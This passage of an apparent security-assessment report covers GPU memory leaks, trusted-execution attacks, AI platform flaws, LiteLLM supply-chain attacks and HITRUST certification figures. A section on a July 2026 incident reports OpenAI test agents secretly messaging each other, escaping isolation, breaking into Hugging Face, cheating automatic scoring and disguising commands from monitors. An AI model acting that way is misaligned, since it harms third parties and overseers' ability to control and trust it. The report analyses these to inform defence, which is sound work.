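Monitoring is useful but incomplete. In the GPUThor tests, the A6000 reported itself as faulty within 18 hours, which an administrator would be unlikely to miss. But Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter became unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the most dangerous errors do not appear in the record of failed memory rows.

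### Data left behind on a shared GPU

*LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a simpler failure. GPU programs use a small, fast working area called local memory. On many GPUs, nothing cleared this memory between programs, so a program could read what somebody else's program had left there.

The researchers demonstrated the leak with two programs. One kept writing recognisable values to local memory, and the other kept looking for them. They also used the leak to listen in on a language model's responses. The attacker only needed to run a program on the same GPU. Others had found similar leaks on NVIDIA cards before 2024.

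The remedy is to clear the GPU's memory between users. A general IT assessment covers this in principle, since NIST's catalogue has a control against leaks through shared resources. But an assessor might apply that control only to disks and ordinary memory and overlook the GPU. Adding accelerators to the scope would close this gap without a new requirement.

### Protected execution and physical access

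*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, on the protected execution environments in recent Intel and AMD server processors. The researchers placed a device between a server's memory and its slot, recorded the encrypted data passing through, and worked out secret keys from it. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this group built its own from secondhand parts for less than $1,000.

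The attack exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repetitions and use them to extract secrets. Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance.

Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen key to forge the reports that customers rely on for remote attestation. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation for protected GPU computing while running the work unprotected, and presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. A customer who relied on attestation as ETSI describes it would not have detected any of this.

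Intel and AMD published advisories, but SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that both companies consider physical attacks outside the threats their products are meant to resist. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that Intel issued no CVE number and cannot fix the encryption by updating the processor's internal code. AMD does not plan a firmware update.

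An ordinary IT assessment is useful here because it routinely checks physical security, including locked server rooms and visitor records. These make it harder for the attacker to open the server, install the device and modify the operating system, all of which the attack requires.

These controls are less reassuring in deployment B. The company might use protected execution because it does not want to trust the rental firm's employees, but those employees have keys to the server room, so the company would have to trust the firm to supervise them. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of the technology have begun to verify that a processor is in a secure location before giving it any secrets. An assessor could ask for evidence of the processor's location along with the attestation report.

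### What deployments A, B and C expose

The experiments required very different kinds of access, which the three deployments do not provide equally. None of these attacks applies to deployment D.

| Experiment | Access the attacker needed | A: model over an API | B: tuned model on rented GPUs | C: own predictive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | A way to add training or tuning examples | Supplier's training data | Original training data and patient notes | Admissions data, though the experiments covered only language models |
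| Adaptive prompt injection | A way to add text to prompts, and usually feedback | Referral letters and other notes | Referral letters and other notes | None if the model reads only tables |
| Backdoored weights | Control of a model before release | Supplier's model | Downloaded model | None if the company trains from scratch |
| GPUHammer and its successors | A program on a vulnerable GPU | Supplier's GPUs | Rented GPUs, especially shared ones | Its own GPUs, if an intruder or untrusted software can use them |
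| LeftoverLocals | A program on the same GPU | Supplier's GPUs | Rented GPUs, if shared | Its own GPUs, if several people use them |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the host | Supplier's data centre | Rental firm's data centre | Its own server room |

Attacks on models usually need less access than attacks on accelerators. A patient or another clinic can send a letter, and a stranger can publish a document or a model, but to attack an accelerator, someone must at least run a program on it. Deployment B is the most exposed because it combines a downloaded model, outside text and rented hardware. Deployment A may face many of the same attacks, but the company can do little about most of them except ask the supplier for evidence.

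### Are accelerator attacks worth an assessor's time?

There are good reasons to leave accelerator attacks out of most assessments. A criminal who wants patient notes can try stolen passwords or unpatched servers, which takes far less skill than flipping bits on a particular type of card. With error correction on, GPUThor needed days of preparation on a machine the researchers controlled. They found no errors on the HBM cards they tried. Few assessors could repeat their experiments. In deployment C, an attacker would usually have to break into the company's machines first, so the ordinary controls would already have failed.

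This argument is weaker for shared cloud hardware. If a provider lets customers take turns on a GPU, an attacker can rent the necessary access without breaking in. With error correction off, GPUThor took about a minute to complete the whole takeover, including the search for usable errors. The Next Web reported that the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November 2026, and the release may reduce the skill an attacker needs.

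A GPU with only one customer is not completely safe either. The Next Web points out that a downloaded model or software package may run untrusted code on it. The vLLM flaw that Shi and colleagues used would have given an attacker similar access.

The reply is stronger for deployment B, mainly because the basic checks take little effort. An assessor can ask the rental firm which card it uses, who else can run programs on it, and whether error correction and the IOMMU are on. If the card has HBM and no other customer uses it at the same time, the assessor has little reason to examine Rowhammer further. If strangers share an A5000 with error correction off, the company should move the patient notes to another machine.

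## Flaws, internet scans and incidents in deployed AI systems

Most of the serious flaws and break-ins reported in deployed AI systems involve the AI platform. Attackers have usually got in with stolen keys, through servers without passwords, or through software that runs untrusted code.

### What the platform's programs can reach

An AI platform usually includes several programs that an ordinary software company might not have. Each can reach something an attacker wants:

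- **Serving software**, such as vLLM, handles every prompt and answer and can read the weights.
- **GPU container tools** let programs in containers use the accelerator. They run with high privileges on the host machine, so a flaw in them can expose everything else on it.
- **Model hubs**, such as Hugging Face, store models and datasets that people share. A hub processes files from strangers and holds its users' access keys.
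- **Training schedulers**, such as Ray, spread a job over many machines. Their purpose is to run whatever code a user submits, on expensive hardware and close to the training data.
- **Model gateways**, such as LiteLLM, pass an application's requests to models from several suppliers, and store a key for each supplier.

In *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, Cornelißen (2026) calls the keys in a gateway the most valuable in an AI system. The hospital software company might use a gateway in deployment A, serving software and container tools in B, and a scheduler in C. It would need none of these for D.

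Many people who find flaws in this software work for companies that sell protection against them, so they may overestimate the danger. Official vulnerability records and the makers' bulletins are a better guide to which versions are affected and how severe a flaw is.

### A flaw in NVIDIA's container tools

In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in its Container Toolkit, which connects containers to its GPUs. *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates its severity 9.0 out of 10. An attacker who could start a specially prepared container could run code with elevated permissions, and might then read or alter other data on the machine. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) describes the flaw as a threat to managed AI cloud services. Some of these services let customers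 run their own containers on shared GPUs, as the rental firm in deployment B might.

Wiz, a cloud security company that publicised the flaw, estimated that it affected 37% of cloud environments, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk*. That is a vendor's estimate, and many of those environments may never run an untrusted container. The GCVE (2025) record includes an assessment by the US agency CISA, which knew of no attacks that used the flaw. CISA made the assessment within a day of the disclosure, so it does not cover later attacks.

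The fix was an ordinary update. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* describes a check that finds outdated copies of the toolkit, so an assessor with a common scanner could spot them without knowing anything about AI. But the scanner would have to run on the GPU hosts. If the rental firm maintains the toolkit in B, the hospital company cannot run the scan and has to ask the firm for the result.

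### The same mistake in several serving programs

Developers of model-serving software often reuse each other's code. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that an unsafe way of passing messages had spread between several projects through such reuse. The receiving program unpacked each message with pickle, a Python format that can carry commands as well as data, so anyone who could send it a message could make it run code.

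Oligo had first found the mistake in Meta's Llama Stack, which Meta fixed in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, SGLang, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve. According to a comment in one SGLang file, the developers had adapted that file from vLLM.

Going by the official records, the danger seems smaller than this list of well-known names implies. NVIDIA rated its flaw, CVE-2025-23254, at 8.8, but an attacker needed local access to the server. The vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, was rated 8.0 and affected only an older engine running across several machines, which vLLM had already stopped using by default.

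Copied code is still hard to assess because each project fixes its own copy at its own pace, and scanners may miss any copy without a CVE number. For deployment B, it would be more useful to check whether anything outside the serving cluster can reach the ports its machines use to communicate with each other. Blocking outside access to those ports protects every copy of the flaw from outsiders, including copies nobody has reported.

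### Model files that run code when loaded

Developers have also used pickle to save models, so loading a downloaded model can run an attacker's program. Model hubs scan for such files, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre reports that 2025 research found people still uploading malicious models that the scans did not flag. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware in a model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan, and the model may perform as well as before.

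The Centre recommends file formats that can hold weights but no executable code, and notes that they rarely have significant drawbacks. It also recommends loading options that accept only weights, but a flaw in the loader can defeat these. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw with a severity of 9.3 that let a crafted file run code even with the weights-only option on. They had already fixed it in version 2.6. Rankiteo, a company that scores other firms' security, lists a critical 2026 flaw, CVE-2026-4372, in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading and running models.

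An assessor can check all of this in deployment B fairly easily. The company should be able to show the format of the model it downloaded and the version of the library that opened it. It should also open any new model first on a machine with no patient notes or useful passwords. These are ordinary precautions for a program from the internet, but an assessor who thinks of a model as data would not ask for them.

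### What internet scans find

Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from the same machine. It does not require a password, so if the owner opens it to the internet, anyone who finds it can use the model.

In January 2026 the security company SentinelOne and Censys, which scans internet addresses worldwide and records which programs respond, published a study of such hosts. Over 293 days, the researchers counted about 175,000 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Nearly half advertised that their models could call tools, so a stranger might be able to use those models to operate other software.

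Cisco's researchers reported only about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in 2025, about a fifth of which had a model ready to use. Much of the difference between this and the larger count from SentinelOne and Censys comes from the method. Cisco quickly searched an existing index, while SentinelOne and Censys counted every address that responded at any time in nearly ten months. Home connections change address, so the larger count probably includes some computers more than once, and many of the hosts were online only briefly.

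Internet scans also miss servers behind a company firewall, which an intruder or a dishonest employee could still reach. An open port does not show whether the model handles sensitive data, such as patient notes, or whether anyone has misused it.

The hospital software company can scan its own addresses in an afternoon, but that scan won't find the test server that a developer set up at home with a copy of the tuned weights. A scope based on the company's list of servers would also leave that machine out, so an assessor would have to ask where copies of the model have gone.

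### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Attackers have already exploited this kind of exposure in Ray. Its job submission interface did not require a password, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the cluster. The US vulnerability database lists this as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw, because it tells customers to run Ray only inside a controlled network.

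In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into exposed Ray clusters since September 2023. They used the accelerators to mine cryptocurrency and stole passwords and access keys, and they could have altered models in training. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which the malware spread from one cluster to another. By then it counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, though not all of them had necessarily been compromised.

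Oligo pointed out that some scanning tools ignored the CVE because Anyscale disputed it, so a company could pass a vulnerability scan while its cluster was open to anyone. An ordinary test from outside the network would have found the open interface if the tester knew the cluster existed.

### Two attacks through LiteLLM

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. Both versions contained malware that collected passwords and keys from the machines it reached.

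The attack began in Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used when building its software. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), a compromised copy of Trivy exposed the token LiteLLM used to publish packages. Trend Micro instead describes hijacked maintainer accounts, but PyPI is the better source because it worked with LiteLLM on the response. The attack was soon discovered because a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without the bug, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

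PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions before it blocked them, two hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM (2026) put the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because it runs the index and has the download records. The number of victims is less certain, since automated systems may download the same package many times a day. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, gives 434,000 affected software pipelines. That is more than three times the downloads PyPI counted, so it may include pipelines that never installed the malware.

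PyPI also worked out how many users were installing whatever version was newest. LiteLLM normally has around 1,700 installations a minute, and the malicious versions made up 40% to 50% of the expected total during the attack. The other users had pinned the version in advance and were safe. PyPI recommends pinning versions with a lock file, which records the hash of each package, and waiting perhaps three days before installing a new release.

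LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes isolated environments and stronger checks between stages. But on 21 October, the new process built, signed and published another malicious version.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace this attack to a master key that somebody at LiteLLM itself put in a public repository in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. The attacker used the key to get into an internal tool for running AI agents and found a token there that gave control over LiteLLM's code. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve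 them.

The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. According to Cornelißen, it took cloud passwords, passwords saved in browsers and the suppliers' keys from the gateway's database. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon accounts to see which AI models those accounts could use.

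A signature would not have warned anybody, because LiteLLM's own process had signed the package. After the March attack, PyPI recommended a publishing method that lets users notice when a release has bypassed the normal process, but the October release went through that process. A three-day waiting period would have worked in both cases. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises companies to scan for known flaws and install those fixes without waiting.

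LiteLLM has also leaked keys without an attacker. In March 2026 it disclosed that some customers' guardrails, the filters that check prompts and answers, could cause the gateway to record access keys in its logs in readable form. Anyone allowed to read the logs could copy the keys. HITRUST requires both filters and logs, so a company could create this leak while meeting both requirements.

Attackers have also targeted other AI packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that in May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of the package for calling Mistral's models, along with malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM was not affected because it calls Mistral directly, without the package. Plexal and Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre describe a 2022 case in which attackers uploaded a package that imitated a component of PyTorch and stole data from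 its users.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products have. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

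The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal copy of JFrog's Artifactory, a program that stores packages and fetches them from outside. Many agents shared one password for it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other messages in Artifactory in May, without needing to exploit a flaw. Agents later used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to gain administrator rights and reach the internet.

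OpenAI had several warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious traffic. Staff traced it to the tests but decided not to stop them. On 5 July they found that somebody had taken over the package server. They shut it down, removed the shared password from new tests and blocked the flaws they knew about. They resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the end of 9 July agents had found another way out.

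The agents looked for material about their tests on Hugging Face and found 14 of its users' access keys in a public dataset. One agent then uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software reveal confidential files, and other agents soon used a similar method to run commands. In under 13 hours, the agents expanded their access from one processing program to administrator rights across several clusters. They ran code on 41 processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

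Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intrusion started in the software that processes datasets. The company found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. It used AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to examine the attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A hospital software company could meet the same refusal, and might not be allowed to send logs containing patient data to an outside model, so it is worth choosing a suitable model before an incident occurs.

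METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they worked together to find a way to cheat the automatic scoring. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. In either case, Hugging Face became a target because of a test at another company, which Hugging Face's own assessors could hardly have predicted.

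Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine the later attack on OpenAI's own systems by the agents under investigation, or confirm OpenAI's report. The account of which controls failed therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, though it hired the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings.

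METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, though the two organisations may be describing different records. An assessor who uses an agent's transcript as evidence should compare it with logs from a system that the agent cannot reach.

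### Where each incident began

The table covers only incidents in which a person or an AI agent gained access without permission. It lists the OpenAI and Hugging Face parts of the July break-in separately because different controls failed at each company.

| Incident | Where it began | What it reached | Control that failed | Ordinary or specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray clusters, from 2023 | AI platform: training scheduler | Host machines, accelerators, passwords and keys | Network exposure, no password | Ordinary |
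| LiteLLM, March 2026 | General IT: security scanner used by LiteLLM | Gateway package, then users' machines | Protection of a publishing token; unfixed versions at users | Ordinary |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | AI platform: LiteLLM's tool for running agents | Gateway package, users' machines and cloud accounts | Cancelling an exposed key | Ordinary |
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | AI platform: testing environment | Package server, internet, OpenAI's research clusters | Shared password, isolation, patching, response to alerts; control of the agents' behaviour | Both |
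| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI platform: dataset processing | Host machines, keys, clusters, private code and data | Isolation of untrusted files, protection of keys | Ordinary, in software specific to AI |

The OpenAI row includes patching because of a later episode on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known Linux kernel flaw to take over one of OpenAI's machines. The Artifactory flaws were different because no fix was available until JFrog wrote one. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes now list eight CVEs credited to OpenAI, so any other company with an old copy has an ordinary patching problem.

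### Would a general assessment have been enough?

Four of the five incidents began in the AI platform, but most of the controls that failed were ones any IT assessor would recognise. Someone could reasonably argue that assessors only need to put the platform in scope and apply their usual requirements. Elastic, a security company, calls the route through Hugging Face "familiar" and says its existing detection rules already look for each stage, though it has a commercial interest because it sells those rules. OpenAI similarly says that least privilege, separation of systems and strong authentication are as vital as ever.

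The argument is convincing for Ray, where an assessor who knew about the cluster would only have needed to try connecting to it. It is also convincing for LiteLLM's key, because the company knew in May that it had published the key, and an assessor in June could have asked for proof that the key no longer worked. In the NVIDIA case, an ordinary scan would have been enough once the fix was out.

The argument is less convincing for LiteLLM's customers, because a customer could have passed a general assessment in February and installed the malware in March. An assessor cannot check a package that does not exist yet, but can check whether the company pins package versions and waits before installing new ones. Many ordinary assessments concentrate on how fast a company installs updates, but on 24 March the companies that updated fastest were the ones that got the malware. This is a weakness in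 the usual requirements for all software and has little to do with AI. Even deployment D could have been affected, because the first attack came through a security scanner that any software company might use.

Hugging Face's dataset processing is a more difficult case. Assessors have known for decades that software should not run code from strangers, but to apply that rule here they would have to know that a dataset, like a model file, can contain instructions for the program that opens it. Someone without experience of AI software could easily fail to test for this. The same is true of the internal ports in serving software.

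OpenAI's testing environment is the clearest exception. A good general assessment would probably have objected to the shared password and to restarting the tests so soon after the takeover. But assessors normally treat a company's own programs as trusted, or at worst as faulty. Here they would have had to treat each agent as a skilled attacker already inside, and to consider that hundreds might cooperate. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Its training had also sometimes rewarded models for getting around restrictions. An ordinary set of requirements would not lead an assessor to check for unsolved tasks or for such rewards.

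OpenAI removed Artifactory from that environment, blocked outgoing traffic and put each workload in its own small virtual machine. An IT assessor could check all of these changes. OpenAI is also monitoring the models' written reasoning and changing how it trains them. In early experiments, it found that the instructions and controls from its coding product reduced attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the previous rate. A hospital software company would rarely need that much protection for a model that only summarises notes. But if the company let the model in deployment B order tests and run other programs, the assessor should at least ask what the model could reach by ignoring its instructions.

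The incidents provide much less evidence about attacks on the model itself, because some attacks are easier to notice than others. A stolen cloud account produces a bill and a mining program slows the machine down, whereas a backdoored model or a program that reads leftover GPU memory may go unnoticed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites joint reporting that attackers are already poisoning AI training data, and research from 2025 that found several affected organisations. The Centre gives no details of the cases, so readers cannot judge which controls failed.

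## Certification records and studies of what the requirement sets cover

Certification records could, in principle, show whether companies suffer fewer break-ins after an assessor has examined their model, AI platform and accelerators. HITRUST publishes two related figures, but neither measures the effect of adding AI to an assessment. It reports that its AI requirements cover over 97% of attack techniques, and that 99.62% of the environments it certified did not report a breach in 2025.

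### What "over 97% coverage" means

HITRUST calculates its coverage figure by comparing its AI requirements with ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques involving AI that the US research organisation MITRE maintains. For the first quarter of 2026, HITRUST (2026) reviewed 4,761 articles about threats and 399,764 indicators, which appear to be sightings of individual techniques. Many of the indicators were unrelated to AI, because HITRUST also counted techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary systems.

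A technique seems to count as covered if a HITRUST requirement corresponds to a countermeasure in MITRE's catalogue. For phishing with AI-generated text, voices or faces, MITRE lists two countermeasures: training users and detecting deepfakes. HITRUST matches them with a single requirement, yearly AI security training for the teams that build, deploy or protect AI. A payroll clerk who gets a call in a faked version of the manager's voice may not have had that training. Such a call can also be made without the company's own model, so part of the coverage figure concerns attacks that use AI against people.

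Coverage therefore means that a requirement addresses a technique, not that it has stopped one. HITRUST matches malicious software packages with four requirements, for example, but a company that met all four could still install a malicious package that nobody had detected yet.

The figure also provides little information about hardware. HITRUST has no AI requirements for accelerator memory, firmware or drivers, so it could hardly have reached 97% if it had counted many attacks on them.

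MITRE (2026) now updates its ATLAS list of techniques every month, and one recent project helped to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. For the second quarter, HITRUST (2026) again reported coverage of over 97%, this time based on 435,141 indicators. It did not name the uncovered techniques, so a buyer cannot tell whether any of them matter for a particular product.

The analysis is more useful as a guide to what attackers are doing. HITRUST (2026) reports that the most common threats in the second quarter were familiar ones, such as phishing and malicious packages, and that attackers used AI to carry them out faster and on a larger scale. This is a reason to keep the general IT scope in any assessment of an AI product.

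### The breach-free rate

According to HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026), 99.36% of certified environments reported no breach in 2022. The share was the same in 2023, then rose to 99.41% in 2024 and 99.62% in 2025. HITRUST learns of breaches from certified companies, which must report them under their contracts, from assessors, who ask about them a year into an r2 certificate, and from its own searches of public sources.

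HITRUST compares these rates with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered a breach. This comparison is unfair because the two groups are too different. In one survey, 43% of UK businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, a figure that could include failed attacks. The survey covered whole businesses, whereas HITRUST counts only breaches in the certified environment, which may be a single product. If criminals broke into the hospital software company's office email, the company would count as a victim in the survey but not necessarily in HITRUST's figures.

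Certified companies also have less reason than survey respondents to disclose a breach. A certified company that reports one can expect an investigation and may lose its certificate, while a survey respondent usually loses nothing. Companies that pay for a certificate may also have taken security more seriously before they were certified.

Some breaches from 2025 may still be undiscovered. In the same report, HITRUST quotes IBM's finding that healthcare organisations took an average of 279 days to identify a breach. At that pace, a company would discover an October 2025 breach in July 2026, three months after HITRUST published its figure. HITRUST's *The Cybersecurity Trust Crisis* (2026), the press release for the report, nevertheless describes the environments as having "remained breach-free".

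HITRUST has somewhat better evidence from the US government's list of healthcare breaches, since companies are legally required to report breaches that affect 500 or more people. It checked the 50 largest of the 710 breaches published in 2025 and found that none had occurred in a certified environment. The significance of this result depends on how much of the sector HITRUST certifies. If certified environments made up 2% of the systems at risk, only about one of the 50 breaches would be expected to occur in one even if certification had no effect.

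HITRUST's breach rate covers all certified environments, including those without the AI certificate and those that don't use AI, so even a rate of zero would not settle the question about AI.

### Why a few clean years prove little

HITRUST breaks down its active certificates by industry and type in the *Trust Report*, but gives neither the total nor the number of AI certificates. HDAI, which supplies AI to healthcare organisations, has announced an AI certificate.

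Suppose, for illustration, that 50 systems had held the AI certificate for a full year without a breach. If the true breach rate were 5.8% a year, each system would have a 94.2% chance of avoiding a breach that year, and the chance that all 50 would avoid one would be 0.942^50, or about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect record for 50 systems is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% a year, some 15 times the 0.38% that HITRUST reported for all certified environments in 2025.

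If the AI requirements had no effect and the true annual breach rate were 0.38%, the chance that none of the 50 systems had a breach in a year would still be about 83%. HITRUST would need about 790 AI-certified systems with no breaches in a year to show that their rate was below 0.38%.

### How a system can pass with one weak part

The AI assessment is called ai1 when a company combines it with an e1 or i1, and ai2 when the company combines it with an r2. To pass, according to HITRUST (2024), a company needs an average score of at least 83 across all its AI requirements for an ai1, or 62 for an ai2. The two thresholds are about equally strict, because the maximum ai2 score is typically 75, and 62 is about 83% of 75. The maximum is lower because two of the five maturity levels that assessors can score are optional.

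In an ai1 assessment, the assessor scores each requirement 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, depending on how fully the company has implemented it. Because the pass mark applies to the average, high scores on some parts of the system can make up for low scores on others. The table shows three hypothetical results for deployment B, based on the published total of 44 requirements and the number that name each part. It assumes a score of 100 on all other requirements.

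| Weak part | Requirements that name it | Score on each | Overall average | Reaches 83? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute infrastructure | 3 | 0 | 93.2 | Yes |
| Model tuning and its data | 9 | 25 | 84.7 | Yes |
| The model | 15 | 25 | 74.4 | No |

The company could score zero on every requirement that names the accelerators and still pass comfortably. It could also pass while doing badly on every requirement that names the tuning data, which in B consists of patient notes. Neglecting the model would lower the average more, because more requirements name it. A neglected part might lower the score even less than the table suggests, because most requirements name several parts. For example, if the company encrypted all its AI files except the tuning data, it would still get some credit for encryption.

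HITRUST has other rules that limit the problem. In an ai1, it groups related requirements. If a group averages below 80, the company must write a corrective action plan for each requirement in the group that scored below 100. In other groups, HITRUST recommends fixing the weaknesses but does not require it. In an r2, the AI scores also count towards the average for each subject area, such as access control, and every area must average at least 62. But each area covers the whole system, so a weakness in one layer can be spread over several areas. An e1 or i1 has no such check, because HITRUST leaves the AI scores out of the subject-area averages.

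Results as lopsided as those in the table are probably uncommon. In 2025 the average score was above 99 for an e1 and above 98 for an i1, but these averages are for general assessments and may not hold for AI requirements. Access control was the lowest-scoring area in the e1 for the third year in a row, and it was also a weakness in most of the incidents in deployed AI systems.

### What a customer can learn from the report

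HITRUST has published a sample ai1 report for a fictional company, Chinstrap Penguin Corporation. A customer can learn from it which product the assessor examined, its applications, database and operating system, and the data centre where it runs. The company also answered the three tailoring questions, stating that it uses a generative model, that sensitive data went into the model or its prompts, and that the model is not confidential.

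The product description does not name the model, its version or its supplier, and it does not mention serving software or accelerators. The only outside supplier it names is the firm that owns the data centre. If deployment B had a report like this, a hospital could not tell whether the assessor had looked at the rented GPUs.

Chinstrap Penguin got its certificate despite scoring 25 on a requirement to consider extra protection for training data. The corrective action plan for that requirement is marked "Not Started" and has a target date eight months after the certificate. Chinstrap Penguin also scored 75 on preparing for AI-specific incidents, but did not have to fix this because related requirements scored well enough. Neither weakness appears in the certification letter.

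The sample sorts results by subject area and control, not by layer. A customer with the full report could find the score for each AI requirement, then check HITRUST's specification for the parts of the system that requirement names. This would take an afternoon, and a busy hospital is unlikely to do it for every supplier. HITRUST could spare customers this work by printing an average score for each part of the system.

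The sample also describes the pass mark as an average of 83 in every subject area. HITRUST's FAQ and official advisory both base it on the average of all the AI requirements, so the sample's wording may have come from an ordinary report.

The column in the sample that shows whether the assessment includes or excludes each supplier is worth checking. In 2025, among certificates with suppliers in scope, companies excluded at least one supplier from 13.9% of e1 certificates and 16.9% of i1 certificates. These figures do not separate AI suppliers from others. The rate for AI suppliers could easily be higher, because evidence from model suppliers may be harder to get.

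### Who does the assessing

A score also depends on whether the assessor recognises a problem. HITRUST's working group of assessors did not recommend any AI qualification, but it listed the skills a team should have between them, including knowledge of model types, platforms, RAG, development tools and common attacks on AI. The list does not include accelerators, so a team could satisfy it without anyone who knows how to check GPU firmware or memory.

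The group also recommended that teams have experience assessing AI systems. A team without it can instead file a letter explaining how it made up for the gap, for instance through training before the assessment. That was reasonable in 2024, when few people had such experience, but as a result two certificates from the same year may reflect very different levels of expertise.

HITRUST requires holders of its practitioner certificate, a qualification in its own methods, to do at least half the work on each assessment. In 2025 they did over 85% of it. HITRUST's staff then review every assessment and test a sample of the AI requirements. In 2025, 15% of their queries across all types of assessment were about scope and another 16% were about requirements that assessors had marked as not applicable, so even trained assessors evidently need someone to check what they have left out.

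### An audit of three governance frameworks

Independent researchers have looked for weaknesses in the documents themselves. In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025) examined NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a risk toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read each document line by line and recorded a "concern" wherever following the text as written could weaken security, for example because a process lacked detail or a term such as "acceptable limits" was undefined.

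The researchers found 136 concerns and rated each for likelihood and severity. They then asked four industry experts to review a selection, mostly the more serious ones, and kept a concern only if at least three of the four accepted it.

The best-known results are percentages. Madhavan and colleagues write in their abstract that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. By their formula, however, the figure is the share of the concerns they found that they rated high or extremely high. They did not check how many known attacks the framework would prevent. A document whose only fault was serious would score 100%, and adding a dozen minor faults would lower the percentage and make the document look better.

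The percentages also do not match the paper's own counts:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share calculated from these counts | Share the paper reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69.23%, and 56.41% in the discussion |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

The counts come from the paper's chapters on each framework because one of its tables swaps the figures for NIST and ALTAI. By these counts, the three documents are almost equal, and the ICO toolkit no longer looks much worse than the other two.

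The study has other limits, most of which Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge. The panel had only four experts, the ratings depend on judgement, and the researchers did not estimate how many problems they had missed. They considered each document alone, although a company would normally use it alongside ordinary security controls. They also accept that the documents were never meant to be detailed security requirements, but say that some organisations use them that way.

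The findings are also becoming dated, because the researchers finished in May 2024, two months before NIST released a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that the companion identifies 12 areas of risk and suggests more than 200 actions.

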